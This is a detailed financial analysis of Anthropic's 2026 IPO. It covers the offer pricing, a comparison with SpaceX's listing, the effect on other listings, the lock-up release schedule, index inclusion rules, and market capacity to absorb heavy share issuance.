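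### Did Anthropic charge too little?

Buyers of the public shares gained $14.17 a share by the first close, or $13.9 billion on 980 million shares. Researchers call such a gain "money left on the table". The private buyers gained another $4.4 billion on the same day.

But Anthropic might not have been able to sell its shares at $97.17. A closing price comes from the day's last trades, which involve far fewer than 980 million shares. The company would have needed buyers for the entire offer at that price, and many investors buy into IPOs only because they expect a discount. If it had charged $97, its new shareholders would have been down at least 14% within a week.

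The result also depends heavily on the date. On the day of the low, the same calculation gives the buyers a loss, which would suggest that Anthropic charged too much. On 4 December it gives them a gain of about $37 billion. These changes reflect what investors thought later, which the banks could not have known on 18 November.

The first-day gain suggests that Anthropic could have set a slightly higher price. Investors had ordered several times the available shares and then paid more than the offer price on the exchange. Each extra dollar per share would have raised another $980 million, so an increase of $3, only about 4% of the offer price, would have raised about $2.9 billion.

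### The October forecasts

In October a long-time investor in Anthropic told Fortune's Shawn Tully that he expected the company to sell its shares at a valuation of about $1.8 trillion and that its market value might then reach $2.4 trillion, Chittum reported. With 18.1 billion shares, that would mean an offer price of about $100 and a trading price of up to $133.

The offer price was 17% lower than he expected, but the first close was within 3% of $100. He had judged the market's valuation of Anthropic fairly well but hadn't expected the company to sell its shares at a discount. The highest price by 4 December was about 7% below his upper forecast.

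Some reports of the pricing are therefore misleading. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) cites The Verge and The Wall Street Journal for the claim that demand drove the price well beyond expectations. The price was well above the range announced on 10 November, but existing shareholders had hoped for much more.

Two research firms were more optimistic than the October investor. Kitson reports that both recommended buying the shares, Melius Research with a price target of $155 (a market value of $2.8 trillion) and Needham with a target of $150 ($2.7 trillion).

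### Did Anthropic's success revive other listings?

Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital had suggested in October that a successful Anthropic IPO could restart the market in 2026. "It can help 2027 activity," he also told Chittum.

His argument relied on investors putting their profits into later IPOs, but in the first week there was little profit to reinvest. Anyone who bought at $83 and held was losing money around Thanksgiving, and had a large gain only from about the start of December. Early investors made far more. Terrats names four venture capital firms with stakes worth over ten times what they paid, but most of those gains are unrealized while the lock-up lasts.

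Because of SEC rules, 5 December is also too early to judge part of Kennedy's prediction. A company that had filed only confidentially and waited to see Anthropic's first day could have published its prospectus on 20 November at the earliest. The 15-day wait would have ended on Saturday, 5 December, and its roadshow could have begun the following Monday. Switch was in this position unless it had published a prospectus before Anthropic's debut.

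Companies that already had a public prospectus could move faster, although they would have had to add September-quarter figures. Nscale had one but postponed its IPO to 2027, most likely to March, according to 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年* (2026), a Chinese report of 4 December. The report cites construction problems at Nscale's sites in Britain and Norway, and unsteady confidence in AI infrastructure.

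Nscale was considering delaying its listing before investors could buy Anthropic's shares. Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) appeared on 10 November, the day the roadshow began. The poor first week of trading therefore cannot have caused Nscale's original doubts, and the later recovery did not remove them.

Nscale is an especially useful test because Anthropic is its largest customer. Nscale needs at least $30 billion in debt and equity, partly to complete data centers for Anthropic. The IPO made Anthropic better able to pay Nscale, but it did not solve the problems at the building sites or give Nscale the money to finish the data centers. Investors who want to own AI developers may not want to finance the companies that build for them.

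At last report, SB Energy was still considering a listing in December or 2027. Anthropic's rise did little to ease investors' doubts about SB Energy or Oura, because an AI developer's share price is a poor guide to the value of a data center developer or a ring maker.

DayOne, a data center operator, had been more determined to list than most. Three people familiar with its plans said in late September that it might do so as soon as November, despite higher interest rates and setbacks elsewhere (Wang and Ngui, 2026, *Analysis-Data center IPO hopefuls brave tougher market as investor scrutiny grows*). That was before CoreWeave's fall and the November sell-off.

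The total amount raised is a poor measure of a revival, because much of it came from Anthropic's sale. US companies had raised about $222.6 billion in 106 IPOs on the Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange by 20 November, according to Dealogic data in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Widens Nasdaq’s 2026 Lead Over NYSE in U.S. Listings* (2026). Anthropic and SpaceX accounted for about 70% of that total.

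The number of listings was low before Anthropic's debut. Renaissance Capital, which counts IPOs differently from Dealogic, found 121 in the year to 10 November, 36% fewer than a year earlier. Biopharma was the one busy sector, but most of its new stocks had disappointed investors. Institutional Investor reported that only two of the seven biopharma companies that listed in October were trading above their starting price by 10 November. Lycia Therapeutics was up 70% and the other was up about 2%.

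Forecasts for 2027 modestly support Kennedy. At a Fortune conference on 7 December, Nizar Tarhuni of the data firm PitchBook expected the IPO market to be only slightly busier than in 2026 (Chittum, 2026, *Wall Street’s 2027 IPO outlook*). Ashley MacNeill of the investment firm Vista Equity Partners also expected more listings, but in short periods when the market was open. She thought a wave of successful debuts would require less geopolitical uncertainty, more appetite for risk and predictable business models.

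Tarhuni said it was hard to sell investors a company whose growth depends on results seven or eight years away. This is a problem for companies like SB Energy, whose forecast for its Ohio site runs for about 20 years. A successful sale by Anthropic cannot shorten that wait, though MacNeill thought new measures designed for AI companies might make those companies easier for public investors to understand.

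The history of withdrawn offerings is less encouraging. Dunbar and Foerster found that about 9% of companies that withdraw an offering later return. That figure applies most directly to Firmus and Kepuni, which withdrew their offerings rather than postponing them. If several of the companies that withdrew in 2026 return, that would support Kennedy's argument, though a fall in interest rates could also explain it.

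### Was Anthropic literally the last?

Reuters wrote in *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* that the fall calendar for technology IPOs was "down to just Anthropic". Gravitics, the small space company, may be an exception. It was still preparing its reduced offering when Chittum wrote on 21 October. Institutional Investor counted two October IPOs outside biopharma but did not name them, so Gravitics may have been one. If Gravitics listed after 22 October, Anthropic was not the only technology company left on the calendar, but Anthropic could still have been the last to list.

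The first three companies expected to list in November were all in health care rather than technology, and one of them, the dental company vVardis, reduced the size of its offering, according to The CODEW's *IPO Watch* (2026). The same article covers the Hong Kong listing of Adaspace, an AI satellite company, so the claim that Anthropic was the last technology listing of the fall could only apply to the United States.

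The evidence for the period after 19 November supports calling Anthropic the last large technology listing known by 5 December, though a smaller company may have listed without attracting much attention. Fall also had 16 days left, enough time for one more roadshow before Christmas.

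## How does Anthropic's listing compare with SpaceX's?

Anthropic broke a record that SpaceX had held for five months. SpaceX launches rockets, runs the satellite internet service Starlink and has owned xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, since February 2026. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led both offerings. Each company joined the Nasdaq a little over three weeks after publishing its prospectus, and their shares gained almost the same percentage on the first day.

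### SpaceX's sale and its shares since June

SpaceX gave investors a single price instead of a range. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 3 June, offers 555,555,555 shares at an expected $135 each, and the company kept that price on 11 June. It raised $75 billion by selling about 4% of its stock. Investors had ordered more than $250 billion of shares, roughly three and a half to four times the amount on offer, according to Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026).

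SpaceX's shares closed at $160.95 on 12 June, 19% above the offer price, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Analysts called it a "Goldilocks" debut because the gain rewarded buyers without suggesting that SpaceX had sold its shares far too cheaply. The shares had opened at $150, and in mid-June, a few days after the debut, they briefly reached $225.64, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). At 67% above the offer price, SpaceX did appear to have charged too little.

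The shares then fell about as quickly as they had risen. On 23 June SpaceX (2026) priced $25 billion of bonds, mainly to repay a short-term loan, and its stock dropped around the time of the sale. Two days later The New York Times reported that OpenAI's advisers had cited SpaceX's volatile shares as a reason to wait. The advisers had seen less than two weeks of trading, and the shares later fell further, dropping below $135 in July and closing at about $114.50 on 3 August, roughly half their peak. The fall erased nearly $1.5 trillion of market value, about as much as Anthropic was worth when it listed.

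SpaceX's second-quarter revenue rose 92% from a year earlier to $7.81 billion, according to its first results after the listing. Starlink had doubled its subscribers to 12 million. The shares rose 9.4% to $125.33 on the day of the report but fell more than 8% in after-hours trading after the results came out, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). Fortune (2026) attributed the stock's decline over the summer to worries that Musk had oversold the company's prospects.

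Hughes wrote that by 30 October SpaceX had narrowly beaten the stock market since its listing. That suggests the shares had climbed back above the $135 offer price, if the comparison starts there. A buyer who got shares in the offering and held them until then would have had an unremarkable return.

### The two listings side by side

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 12 June | 19 November |
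| Offer price | $135, announced in advance | $83, above a range of $70–78 |
| Money raised, base offer | $75.0 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Money raised, with over-allotment shares | $86.2 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Share of company sold, base offer | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Share of company sold, with over-allotment shares | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Market value at the offer price | $1.77 trillion | About $1.5 trillion |
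| Market value at the first close | $2.1 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| First-day gain | 19% | 17% |
| Value as a multiple of 2025 revenue | 95 | 326 |
| Value as a multiple of quarterly revenue times four | 57 (April–June) | 22 (July–September) |
| Operating loss | $2.6 billion in 2025 | $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 4.5% | About 5% in late October |

The market values are not quite comparable. The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026) values SpaceX at $1.77 trillion, which implies about 13.1 billion shares and excludes shares the company may issue later. Anthropic's fully diluted value includes such shares. Counting both companies the same way would widen SpaceX's lead. A fully diluted count may also explain why Bloomberg's *What to Know About SpaceX’s Record-Breaking IPO* (2026) puts SpaceX's value at the first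 close at $2.2 trillion.

SpaceX and Anthropic shares made similar first-day gains but moved in opposite directions after they opened. SpaceX opened 11% above its offer price and kept rising, so people who bought at the first trade had a gain by the close. Anthropic opened 34% above its offer price and lost half of that gain during the day. At the close, buyers in SpaceX's offering had gained $16.6 billion and buyers in Anthropic's had gained $16.0 billion, including the over-allotment shares.

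SpaceX's shares stayed above the offer price for about a month, while Anthropic's fell below it within a week. But by 4 December Anthropic's shares had been trading for just over two weeks. At the same stage, SpaceX's buyers did not yet know that their shares would soon fall below the offer price.

### Which was the larger offering?

Anthropic's listing was about 8% larger than SpaceX's. On the day of the debut, Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) based its headline on the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its base offer. The comparable figure for SpaceX is $75 billion.

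The confusion began after SpaceX's banks used their over-allotment option in full, and many articles from mid-June gave the size of its IPO as $86 billion. In November, The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) and others reported $81 billion for Anthropic. A reader comparing the two figures would conclude that SpaceX still held the record.

On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that its banks had used their full option too, which brought the offering to 1.127 billion shares, worth $93.5 billion. Both options were 15% of the base offer, so Anthropic's lead is 8% with or without them. The banks had already bought the extra shares from Anthropic, so the option gave them no reason to buy on the exchange when the price fell below $83 the following week.

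SpaceX's reported total needs a small correction because it is after the banks' fee, while Anthropic's $93.5 billion is before fees. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives "gross proceeds" of about $85.7 billion, but 638,888,888 shares at $135 come to $86.25 billion. The difference is the fee, which was 90 cents a share, or $500 million, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), and SpaceX paid no fee on the over-allotment shares.

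| | SpaceX | Anthropic | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base offer | $75.0 billion | $81.3 billion | 8% |
| With over-allotment shares | $86.2 billion | $93.5 billion | 8% |
| Received by the company, before fees | $86.2 billion | $91.6 billion | 6% |
| With Anthropic's private placement | $86.2 billion | $119.5 billion | 39% |

The third row leaves out the shares that Anthropic's existing owners sold. The last row measures how much money Anthropic could raise in one week. It includes the private placement, so it is not a fair comparison of IPOs. The buyers in the private placement were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or run data centers.

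SpaceX still holds the record for the highest company value at listing, but Anthropic has taken its record for money raised. Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the banks, calls SpaceX's June sale the largest ever by both measures in *SpaceX $75 billion IPO*. Anthropic had a lower valuation than SpaceX but raised more because it sold a larger share of its stock. If it had sold 4.2%, as SpaceX did, its base offer would have raised about $64 billion. News reports had predicted that Anthropic would take both records. In August, Edwards (2026) reasoned in *Anthropic reportedly plans a $2 trillion IPO in October* that a valuation above SpaceX's would make Anthropic's public offering the largest ever, but a company's valuation doesn't determine how much stock it sells.

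### Rockets and satellites against faster growth

Hughes argued before the sale that Anthropic was harder to value than SpaceX, which had a long-established launch business and could use Starlink's profits to pay for its AI plans. Starlink earned about $4.4 billion before interest and tax in 2025. Even at a very high price of 100 times that profit, it would have been worth $440 billion, a quarter of what investors paid for SpaceX. Much of the rest depended on AI. *AI’s mega stock deals raise specter of more shares than buyers* (Wittenstein and Ren, 2026) reported that Wall Street expected xAI to provide most of SpaceX's growth, and xAI was a much smaller AI business than Anthropic. Starlink gave investors some protection if the AI plans failed, but the price was still hard to justify.

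Wittenstein and Ren also give SpaceX's operating loss for 2025 as $6.4 billion, which is probably the loss of the AI division alone. Including Starlink's profit and a loss of about $0.7 billion on launches, the whole company lost $2.6 billion to $2.7 billion, or about 14 cents for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic lost 3 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter.

Anthropic appeared much cheaper than SpaceX relative to sales, but the usual comparison exaggerates the difference. In June, The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* put SpaceX's price at over 90 times revenue and Anthropic's at about 20 times. The first figure divides SpaceX's value by its 2025 revenue. The second divides Anthropic's value in its last private round by its annualized revenue in May 2026, which was already about ten times its revenue for all of 2025. Using 2025 revenue for both companies would make Anthropic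 far more expensive than SpaceX.

Recent quarterly revenue is a better basis for comparing companies that grow this fast. By that measure, SpaceX was priced at 57 times revenue and Anthropic at 22, so Anthropic was still cheaper, but the gap was smaller than in the Irish Times comparison. SpaceX's buyers also had to guess the quarter's revenue, because the quarter had not ended when they bought.

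Anthropic's growth had slowed between the two listings. The Irish Times cited the economist Noah Smith, who considered the valuation relatively conservative for a company growing by about 130% a quarter. By November, Anthropic's growth had fallen to 47% a quarter, still much faster than SpaceX's 92% a year, which is equivalent to about 18% a quarter.

Anthropic was also a SpaceX customer. In May it had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity in Memphis. The payments would total $15 billion over a full year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. Some of the AI revenue that SpaceX could show investors in June therefore came from Anthropic, which had to explain the expense to its own investors in November.

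Neither company offered its new shareholders much influence. Musk held about 82.4% of SpaceX's votes after the sale, compared with the 50.1% of the general vote that Anthropic's prospectus gives its founders.

### How different were June and November?

The market was also nervous before SpaceX's listing in June, though people tend to remember it as a product of good times. On 5 June, a week before the debut, the Nasdaq 100 fell 4.8%, its worst day in more than a year, Wittenstein and Ren reported. Investors were starting to ask whether AI shares had risen too far. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026) describes the successful first day as a relief for the entire stock market, which suggests that investors had been worried. Similarly, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% two weeks before Anthropic's debut.

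The June drop interrupted a boom. Even after it, an index of chip makers was up 74% for the year and the S&P 500 was up 7.9%. The November drop followed a month of losses in AI infrastructure, and the market kept falling afterward. On the day Anthropic began trading, the Nasdaq Composite was at its lowest in seven months, lower than at any time in June.

Borrowing costs had also risen, by about half a percentage point for the US government and by much more for CoreWeave. Buyers of other large IPOs had lost money by the time Anthropic set its price.

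Anthropic therefore listed in a worse market than SpaceX did, judging by interest rates, credit and the record of recent listings, but not by how nervous investors were. The worse market affected the result less than one might expect. Anthropic raised more money, and its bankers reported a larger order book, about $450 billion against SpaceX's $250 billion or more. The order books are weak evidence, because investors who had received few SpaceX shares may have inflated their orders more the second time. The worse market probably hurt Anthropic by lowering the price, which was well below what its owners had hoped for in August.

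### What giant offerings can reveal about small ones

Together the two companies raised almost $180 billion from the public in just over five months. That is strong evidence against the idea that smaller companies failed because investors had no money, though the money may not have been available to those companies.

A giant company has advantages in a share sale that a small one cannot copy. SpaceX paid a fee of 0.7% of its base offer, while US companies typically pay 4% to 7%. It sold shares to individuals in a dozen countries outside the United States, many of whom knew Musk's name and would not have considered a data center developer. Index providers had changed their rules so that some funds would have to buy the stock early. Seven large technology companies were ready to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offer price. Lenders also gave the larger company better terms even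 in June, when SpaceX sold bonds at yields between 5.35% and 6.65% and CoreWeave had to pay about three percentage points more than the top of that range.

SpaceX's listing is also the closest thing to a test of whether one big success brings other companies to market. Its first week of trading went better than Anthropic's, yet Nasdaq had far fewer IPOs in the following quarter than a year earlier. This is some evidence against the hope that Anthropic would revive the market, but it is weak because interest rates were rising and SpaceX's buyers were losing money by July, so they had no profits to put into the next offering.

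Demand for giant offerings themselves may also be weaker than the two successes suggest. Investors expected a third company of this size, OpenAI, to list in 2026, but it decided not to. If it had listed in the fall and failed, the year's record for giant IPOs would look much weaker.

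## Could investors absorb so many new shares?

SpaceX and Anthropic both sold all the shares they offered, but many buyers may have had to sell other shares to pay for them. On 10 October, almost six weeks before Anthropic listed, The Irish Times' *Never mind the ‘risk to humanity’, Anthropic’s IPO raises more prosaic concerns* (2026) described Anthropic's plan to raise up to $100 billion as part of a trend that could bring too much stock to market.

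Investors can absorb almost any number of new shares if the price falls far enough. The worry is that share prices will fall, including those of companies that sold no new shares.

### How much stock came to market

Two of the largest sellers were already listed. In June, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced it would issue $80 billion of stock to pay for AI computing. According to Invezz's *As Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI IPO hype builds, markets face liquidity questions*, the plan consisted of $15 billion of common stock, $15 billion of preferred stock that later converts into common stock, $10 billion of stock to be sold to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, and $40 billion for an "at-the-market" program, in which a company sells new shares gradually on the exchange at the current price. Within days the total had grown to $85 billion, Wittenstein and Ren reported.

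Meta's sale in October had a similar structure. Meta first offered $22.5 billion of common stock, plus convertible preferred stock. It then increased the common stock to $25 billion and sold $12.5 billion of the preferred, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln* (2026). Meta used forward sale agreements for the common stock, in which banks typically borrow existing shares and sell them immediately, while the company delivers new shares and collects the money later. Meta also plans an at-the-market program of up to $60 billion, which could start in the first quarter of 2027, according to Dow Jones' *Meta Plans $35 Billion Stock Offering to Power AI Buildout* (2026).

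| Company | Sold or planned in 2026 | Later supply |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $86.2 billion | Shares still under lock-up |
| Anthropic | $119.5 billion, including the private placement | Shares still under lock-up |
| Alphabet | Up to $85 billion | Any part of the plan still unsold |
| Meta | $37.5 billion | Up to $60 billion |
| OpenAI | None | IPO planned for the first half of 2027 |
| Total | Up to $328 billion | |

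Ed Yardeni, who runs an investment research firm, thought fears of such sales were exaggerated. In June he compared the roughly $200 billion that SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI hoped to raise with the $75.6 trillion value of the US stock market. Investors had also bought more than $450 billion of new stock in 2021. Nicholas Colas of DataTrek Research likewise told clients there was "plenty of capital available", even with listed companies also selling shares.

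The $328 billion in the table is only about 0.4% of the market's value, but that value isn't cash that investors can use to buy new shares. Bank of America found in the spring that fund managers had less than 4% of their portfolios in cash. Savers had far more cash elsewhere, including almost $7.9 trillion in money market funds, according to 董 in *超级IPO、超级增发不断！天量融资之下，美股“核心亮点之一”已经没了*. But those funds pay interest at very little risk, so savers may want lower share prices before they switch.

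Other technology companies supplied some of the cash. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom bought part of Meta's offering, Hughes reported, and a few weeks later all three bought Anthropic shares in the private placement. This reduced the amount ordinary funds had to buy, but it used money the chip makers could have returned to their shareholders.

### Buybacks on the other side

When a company buys back its own shares, the sellers receive cash that they can use to buy newly issued shares. Buybacks were so large that net issuance, the value of new shares minus the value of shares bought back, had been negative in the United States since 2003, according to Goldman Sachs research cited by 董.

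Goldman's October forecasts, summarized in 财联社's *高盛：明年，美股1.7万亿美元股票将迎来解禁* (2026), put buybacks well ahead of new share sales in both 2026 and 2027:

| Goldman's estimate | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| New stock sold | $675 billion | $600 billion |
| Buybacks | $1.5 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| Shares coming out of lock-up | Not given | About $1.7 trillion |

The $675 billion would be a record, well above the $540 billion of 2021, but the market has also grown. The $700 billion that Goldman expected in August was only about 1% of the value of US shares, similar to the 2015 to 2019 average, according to 龙 in *股票发行创纪录，高盛却看多标普冲8000*.

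The balance is much closer in 2027. If every owner sold as soon as the lock-up ended, the market would have to absorb $2.3 trillion of stock, while buybacks and cash acquisitions would return a little over $2 trillion to investors. Goldman doubted that all the owners would sell, and concluded that the extra supply would hold down valuations without ending the rise in share prices. The hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones was much more pessimistic. He compared 2027 to the years 2000–2002, when new stock kept arriving after the dot-com bubble had burst, and said he might bet against the market for a whole year, according to 虎嗅网's *解禁1.7万亿、回购1.7万亿，美股最大的一场对赌在2027* (2026).

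Goldman's forecast depends on other companies buying back more shares as the technology giants buy back fewer. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent 64% less on buybacks in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, because they needed the money for data centers. AI spending therefore both adds new shares to the market and reduces buybacks. Goldman expected banks to fill much of the gap, but in mid-October JPMorgan Chase announced that it would reduce its buybacks.

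So far, other companies have made up the difference, and total S&P 500 buybacks rose 15% in the first half of 2026. Goldman's optimism still deserves some caution, because the bank earns fees from share sales and led both SpaceX's and Anthropic's.

Federal Reserve data seem to contradict Goldman's figures. According to The News International's *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs flood US stock market with new supply* (2026), net issuance was $612.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with minus $602.9 billion in 2023. Goldman counted only $252 billion of new stock that quarter before subtracting buybacks, and net issuance cannot exceed gross issuance.

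The most likely explanation is that the Fed's figure is an annual rate, as its quarterly flows usually are, which would make the amount for the quarter about $153 billion. That is still far from Goldman's numbers, because buybacks of $1.5 trillion a year come to about $375 billion a quarter, more than all the new stock Goldman counted. The Fed may also include shares sold by private companies, such as Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, which public investors did not have to buy. Both sets of figures show that supply rose sharply, but they differ on whether it had overtaken buybacks.

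### The shares still under lock-up

Most of the shares that SpaceX and Anthropic could add to the market already exist. Goldman's strategists found that when large companies list with a float below 10%, the float grows to about 46% on average within a year. In May they estimated that this would add roughly $1 trillion of stock to the market by 2027. Their October figure of $1.7 trillion seems to cover all recent offerings, not only the giant ones.

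Ben Snider, who leads the team, said in Goldman Sachs' *What the IPO boom means for the US equity outlook* that "the math does get harder in 2027". He said small floats had helped demand exceed supply in 2026, but the effect would wear off as lock-ups expired.

The estimate for Anthropic depends on which shares are counted. The base offer was 5.4% of the fully diluted count of 18.1 billion, and an increase to 46% would add about $600 billion of stock at the offer price. But Goldman's ratio uses shares outstanding, and Anthropic had only about 13.4 billion of those after the sale, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). On that basis, the float began at 8.4%, including the over-allotment shares, and growth to 46% would add about $420 billion. The higher estimate becomes more realistic as employees exercise stock options and receive new shares.

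Anthropic does not have a single lock-up date. Its prospectus releases the shares in stages:

| Date | Shares released, up to | Value at $120 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | $38 billion |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | $36 billion |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | $36 billion |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | $42 billion |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | $42 billion |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | $204 billion |

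The first release was for current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. Together they could sell at most 10% of their locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Further releases follow each later earnings report. By 2 February up to 2.75 billion shares could be free to trade, more than twice the number in the IPO. After the annual results the figure could reach about 4.5 billion, a third of all shares outstanding.

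Michael Kramer, the fund manager who described the schedule for MarketWatch, expected it to weigh on the price. The shares closed at $88.30 on 20 November, the day he wrote, and were at about $120 two weeks later, although employees had been free to sell some of their stock since the first day. The releases in December and January are also small compared with normal trading. Investors traded 857 million Anthropic shares on the first day, almost three times the number that becomes available on 15 December. The release after the annual results will be much harder for investors to absorb.

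Laura Casares Field and Gordon Hanka studied 1,948 lock-up agreements in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001) and found that share prices typically fell by about 1.5% more than the market in the three days around the expiry. Trading volume rose by 40% and stayed higher. Both effects were much larger for companies backed by venture capital, as Anthropic is, because venture capital funds sold more aggressively than other owners.

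Even a fall as small as 1.5% is surprising, because everyone knows the date in advance and investors should already have allowed for the extra shares. The result suggests that buyers need a discount to take a large amount of stock at once, even when they know it is coming.

SpaceX's shares rose 6% when the first lock-up release, on 6 August, made about 910 million shares available, worth around $100 billion, and more than doubled the float. Goldman's explanation is that owners do not sell everything immediately and usually reinvest much of the proceeds in shares. But SpaceX's stock had already lost about half its value since June, and some investors had probably sold early to avoid the release. The company had also just published results, which could also have moved the price.

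### What index funds buy and sell

When a very large company joins an index, the funds that track the index have to sell other holdings to pay for the new shares, unless savers are adding new money.

Suppose a fund holds $100 million of shares and a newly listed company joins its index with a weight of 1%. The fund buys $1 million of the new company's shares and sells 1% of each of its other holdings. If a chip maker makes up 10% of the fund, the fund sells $100,000 of the chip maker's shares, however well that company is doing.

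Since 1 May 2026, Nasdaq has allowed very large newly listed companies to join the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days instead of at least three months. SpaceX joined on 7 July. If Nasdaq counts the days as it did for SpaceX, Anthropic could join around 11 December, a few days before its next lock-up release. FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell 1000 index of large US companies, and MSCI also shortened their waiting periods.

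S&P Dow Jones Indices refused to change its rules for the S&P 500. A company still has to wait 12 months after listing and show a profit both for the past year and for the latest quarter. SpaceX therefore cannot join before mid-2027, and Anthropic cannot join before November 2027. By then Anthropic's huge accounting loss from the first half of 2026 will no longer count toward the one-year profit test.

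Index funds' first purchases are fairly small. 虎嗅网 puts Nasdaq-100 funds' purchases of SpaceX stock when it joined the index at about $4.3 billion, or 6% of its base offer. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that quick entry into the S&P 500 would have led index funds to buy about $14 billion of SpaceX stock and almost $9 billion of Anthropic's. These sums could still move a newcomer's price because so few of its shares trade at first. Yardeni worried more about this shortage than about a glut. He cited estimates that S&P 500 funds could take nearly a fifth of SpaceX's float within six months, and that funds tracking the Nasdaq-100 and Russell 1000 could take another 24%. S&P refused quick entry, which removed the demand from S&P 500 funds.

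The effect on other companies grows later, when locked-up shares enter the float. The company's weight in many indexes then rises, and funds that track those indexes must again sell some of their other holdings. Rob Arnott, founder of the investment firm Research Affiliates, told Wittenstein and Ren to expect "drip, drip pressure" on older companies. Entry into the S&P 500 could bring another round of sales in 2027 or 2028, perhaps in the same months as some of the largest lock-up releases.

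### Did Anthropic draw money from other AI shares?

Active fund managers can also sell existing holdings to buy a newly listed company, and they are likely to sell the shares that resemble it most. Before 2026, investors who wanted to bet on OpenAI or Anthropic had to buy shares in their suppliers and partners instead. One was Marvell Technology, which makes custom chips for both companies. Its shares had risen 210% in 2026 by early June. Nigel Green of the financial advisory firm DeVere Group expected investors to sell such substitutes once they could own the AI developers directly. Nvidia and Broadcom would be vulnerable for the same reason.

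Matías Braun and Borja Larrain examined 254 IPOs in emerging markets in *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?* (2009). In the month of the IPO, shares that usually moved with the new company's fell relative to shares that did not. The effect was stronger when the IPO was large and when the country's market was less open to foreign money. Anthropic's IPO was exceptionally large, but the US market is very open, so it is unclear from this research whether the effect would be bigger or smaller than usual.

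On 19 November the Nasdaq Composite fell while Anthropic's shares made a strong debut. The index could have fallen because investors sold other technology shares to buy Anthropic. But it had been falling since October, and it might have fallen that day without any IPO.

On 27 November Anthropic gained about 11%, the Nasdaq Composite rose 2.3%, and Broadcom and the chip manufacturer TSMC also rose, according to reports listed in EconoTimes' *U.S. Net Stock Issuance Turns Positive Amid AI Spending and New Financings* (2026). This does not disprove Green's prediction either, because good news about AI lifts Anthropic and its suppliers at the same time, which can hide the effect of investors switching between them. Broadcom and TSMC also owned Anthropic stock by then.

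Any effect is even harder to measure because investors had known since June that Anthropic might list, so a fund that wanted cash for the offering could have sold its chip shares at any time since then. Braun and Larrain could average out such differences in timing because they studied hundreds of offerings, which isn't possible with a single offering.

### How far could prices fall?

In *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021), Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen calculated that each dollar investors move into the stock market from elsewhere raises its total value by about $5, which provides a way to estimate the effect on the whole market. Older theories predict almost no effect, because investors should sell whenever shares become too expensive. Gabaix and Koijen argue that few do, since many large funds have to keep a roughly fixed percentage of their money in stocks.

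The same reasoning implies that a 1% increase in the supply of shares lowers prices by about 5% if no extra money arrives. The $328 billion of stock in the table above is about 0.4% of the market, so it would lower prices by about 2%. By 30 November the S&P 500 was about 8% below its October record and the Nasdaq Composite almost 14%. New stock therefore explains only a small part of the fall, even using this high estimate and ignoring buybacks. SpaceX had also sold its shares long before prices peaked.

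The investment firm GMO expects a much larger effect from lock-ups. It estimates that stocks could fall 15% to 20% over the next 30 months if owners eventually sell about 35% of SpaceX's shares and 40% of Anthropic's. At the two offer prices, those stakes are worth about $1.2 trillion, or 1.6% of the market. Selling them would lower stocks by about 8% under Gabaix and Koijen's ratio, so GMO must be assuming a stronger effect, higher share prices or additional sales by other companies.

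Even 8% is probably too high. An employee who sells Anthropic shares and buys an index fund takes no money out of the stock market. In this calculation, only the proceeds that sellers spend, save elsewhere or pay in tax lower prices. If sellers put half their proceeds back into shares, the estimated fall is 4%. Buybacks would reduce it further.

Strategists at Deutsche Bank, however, argue that companies are issuing so much stock because investors want to buy it, and that the sales will slow the market's rise but not stop it, Hughes reports. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, instead calls the surge in share sales "a symptom of overpricing". The strong demand for Meta's offering fits Deutsche Bank's view, but the failed sales of Firmus and AirTrunk show that investors were selective.

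## Does a surge of share sales warn of a falling market?

Owen Lamont, the Acadian portfolio manager who called the surge in share sales "a symptom of overpricing", cares more about why companies sell shares than about whether the new shares push prices down. Managers know their businesses well and prefer to sell stock when it is expensive. If many companies sell at once, he argues, the market is probably overpriced, even if investors can easily absorb the new shares.

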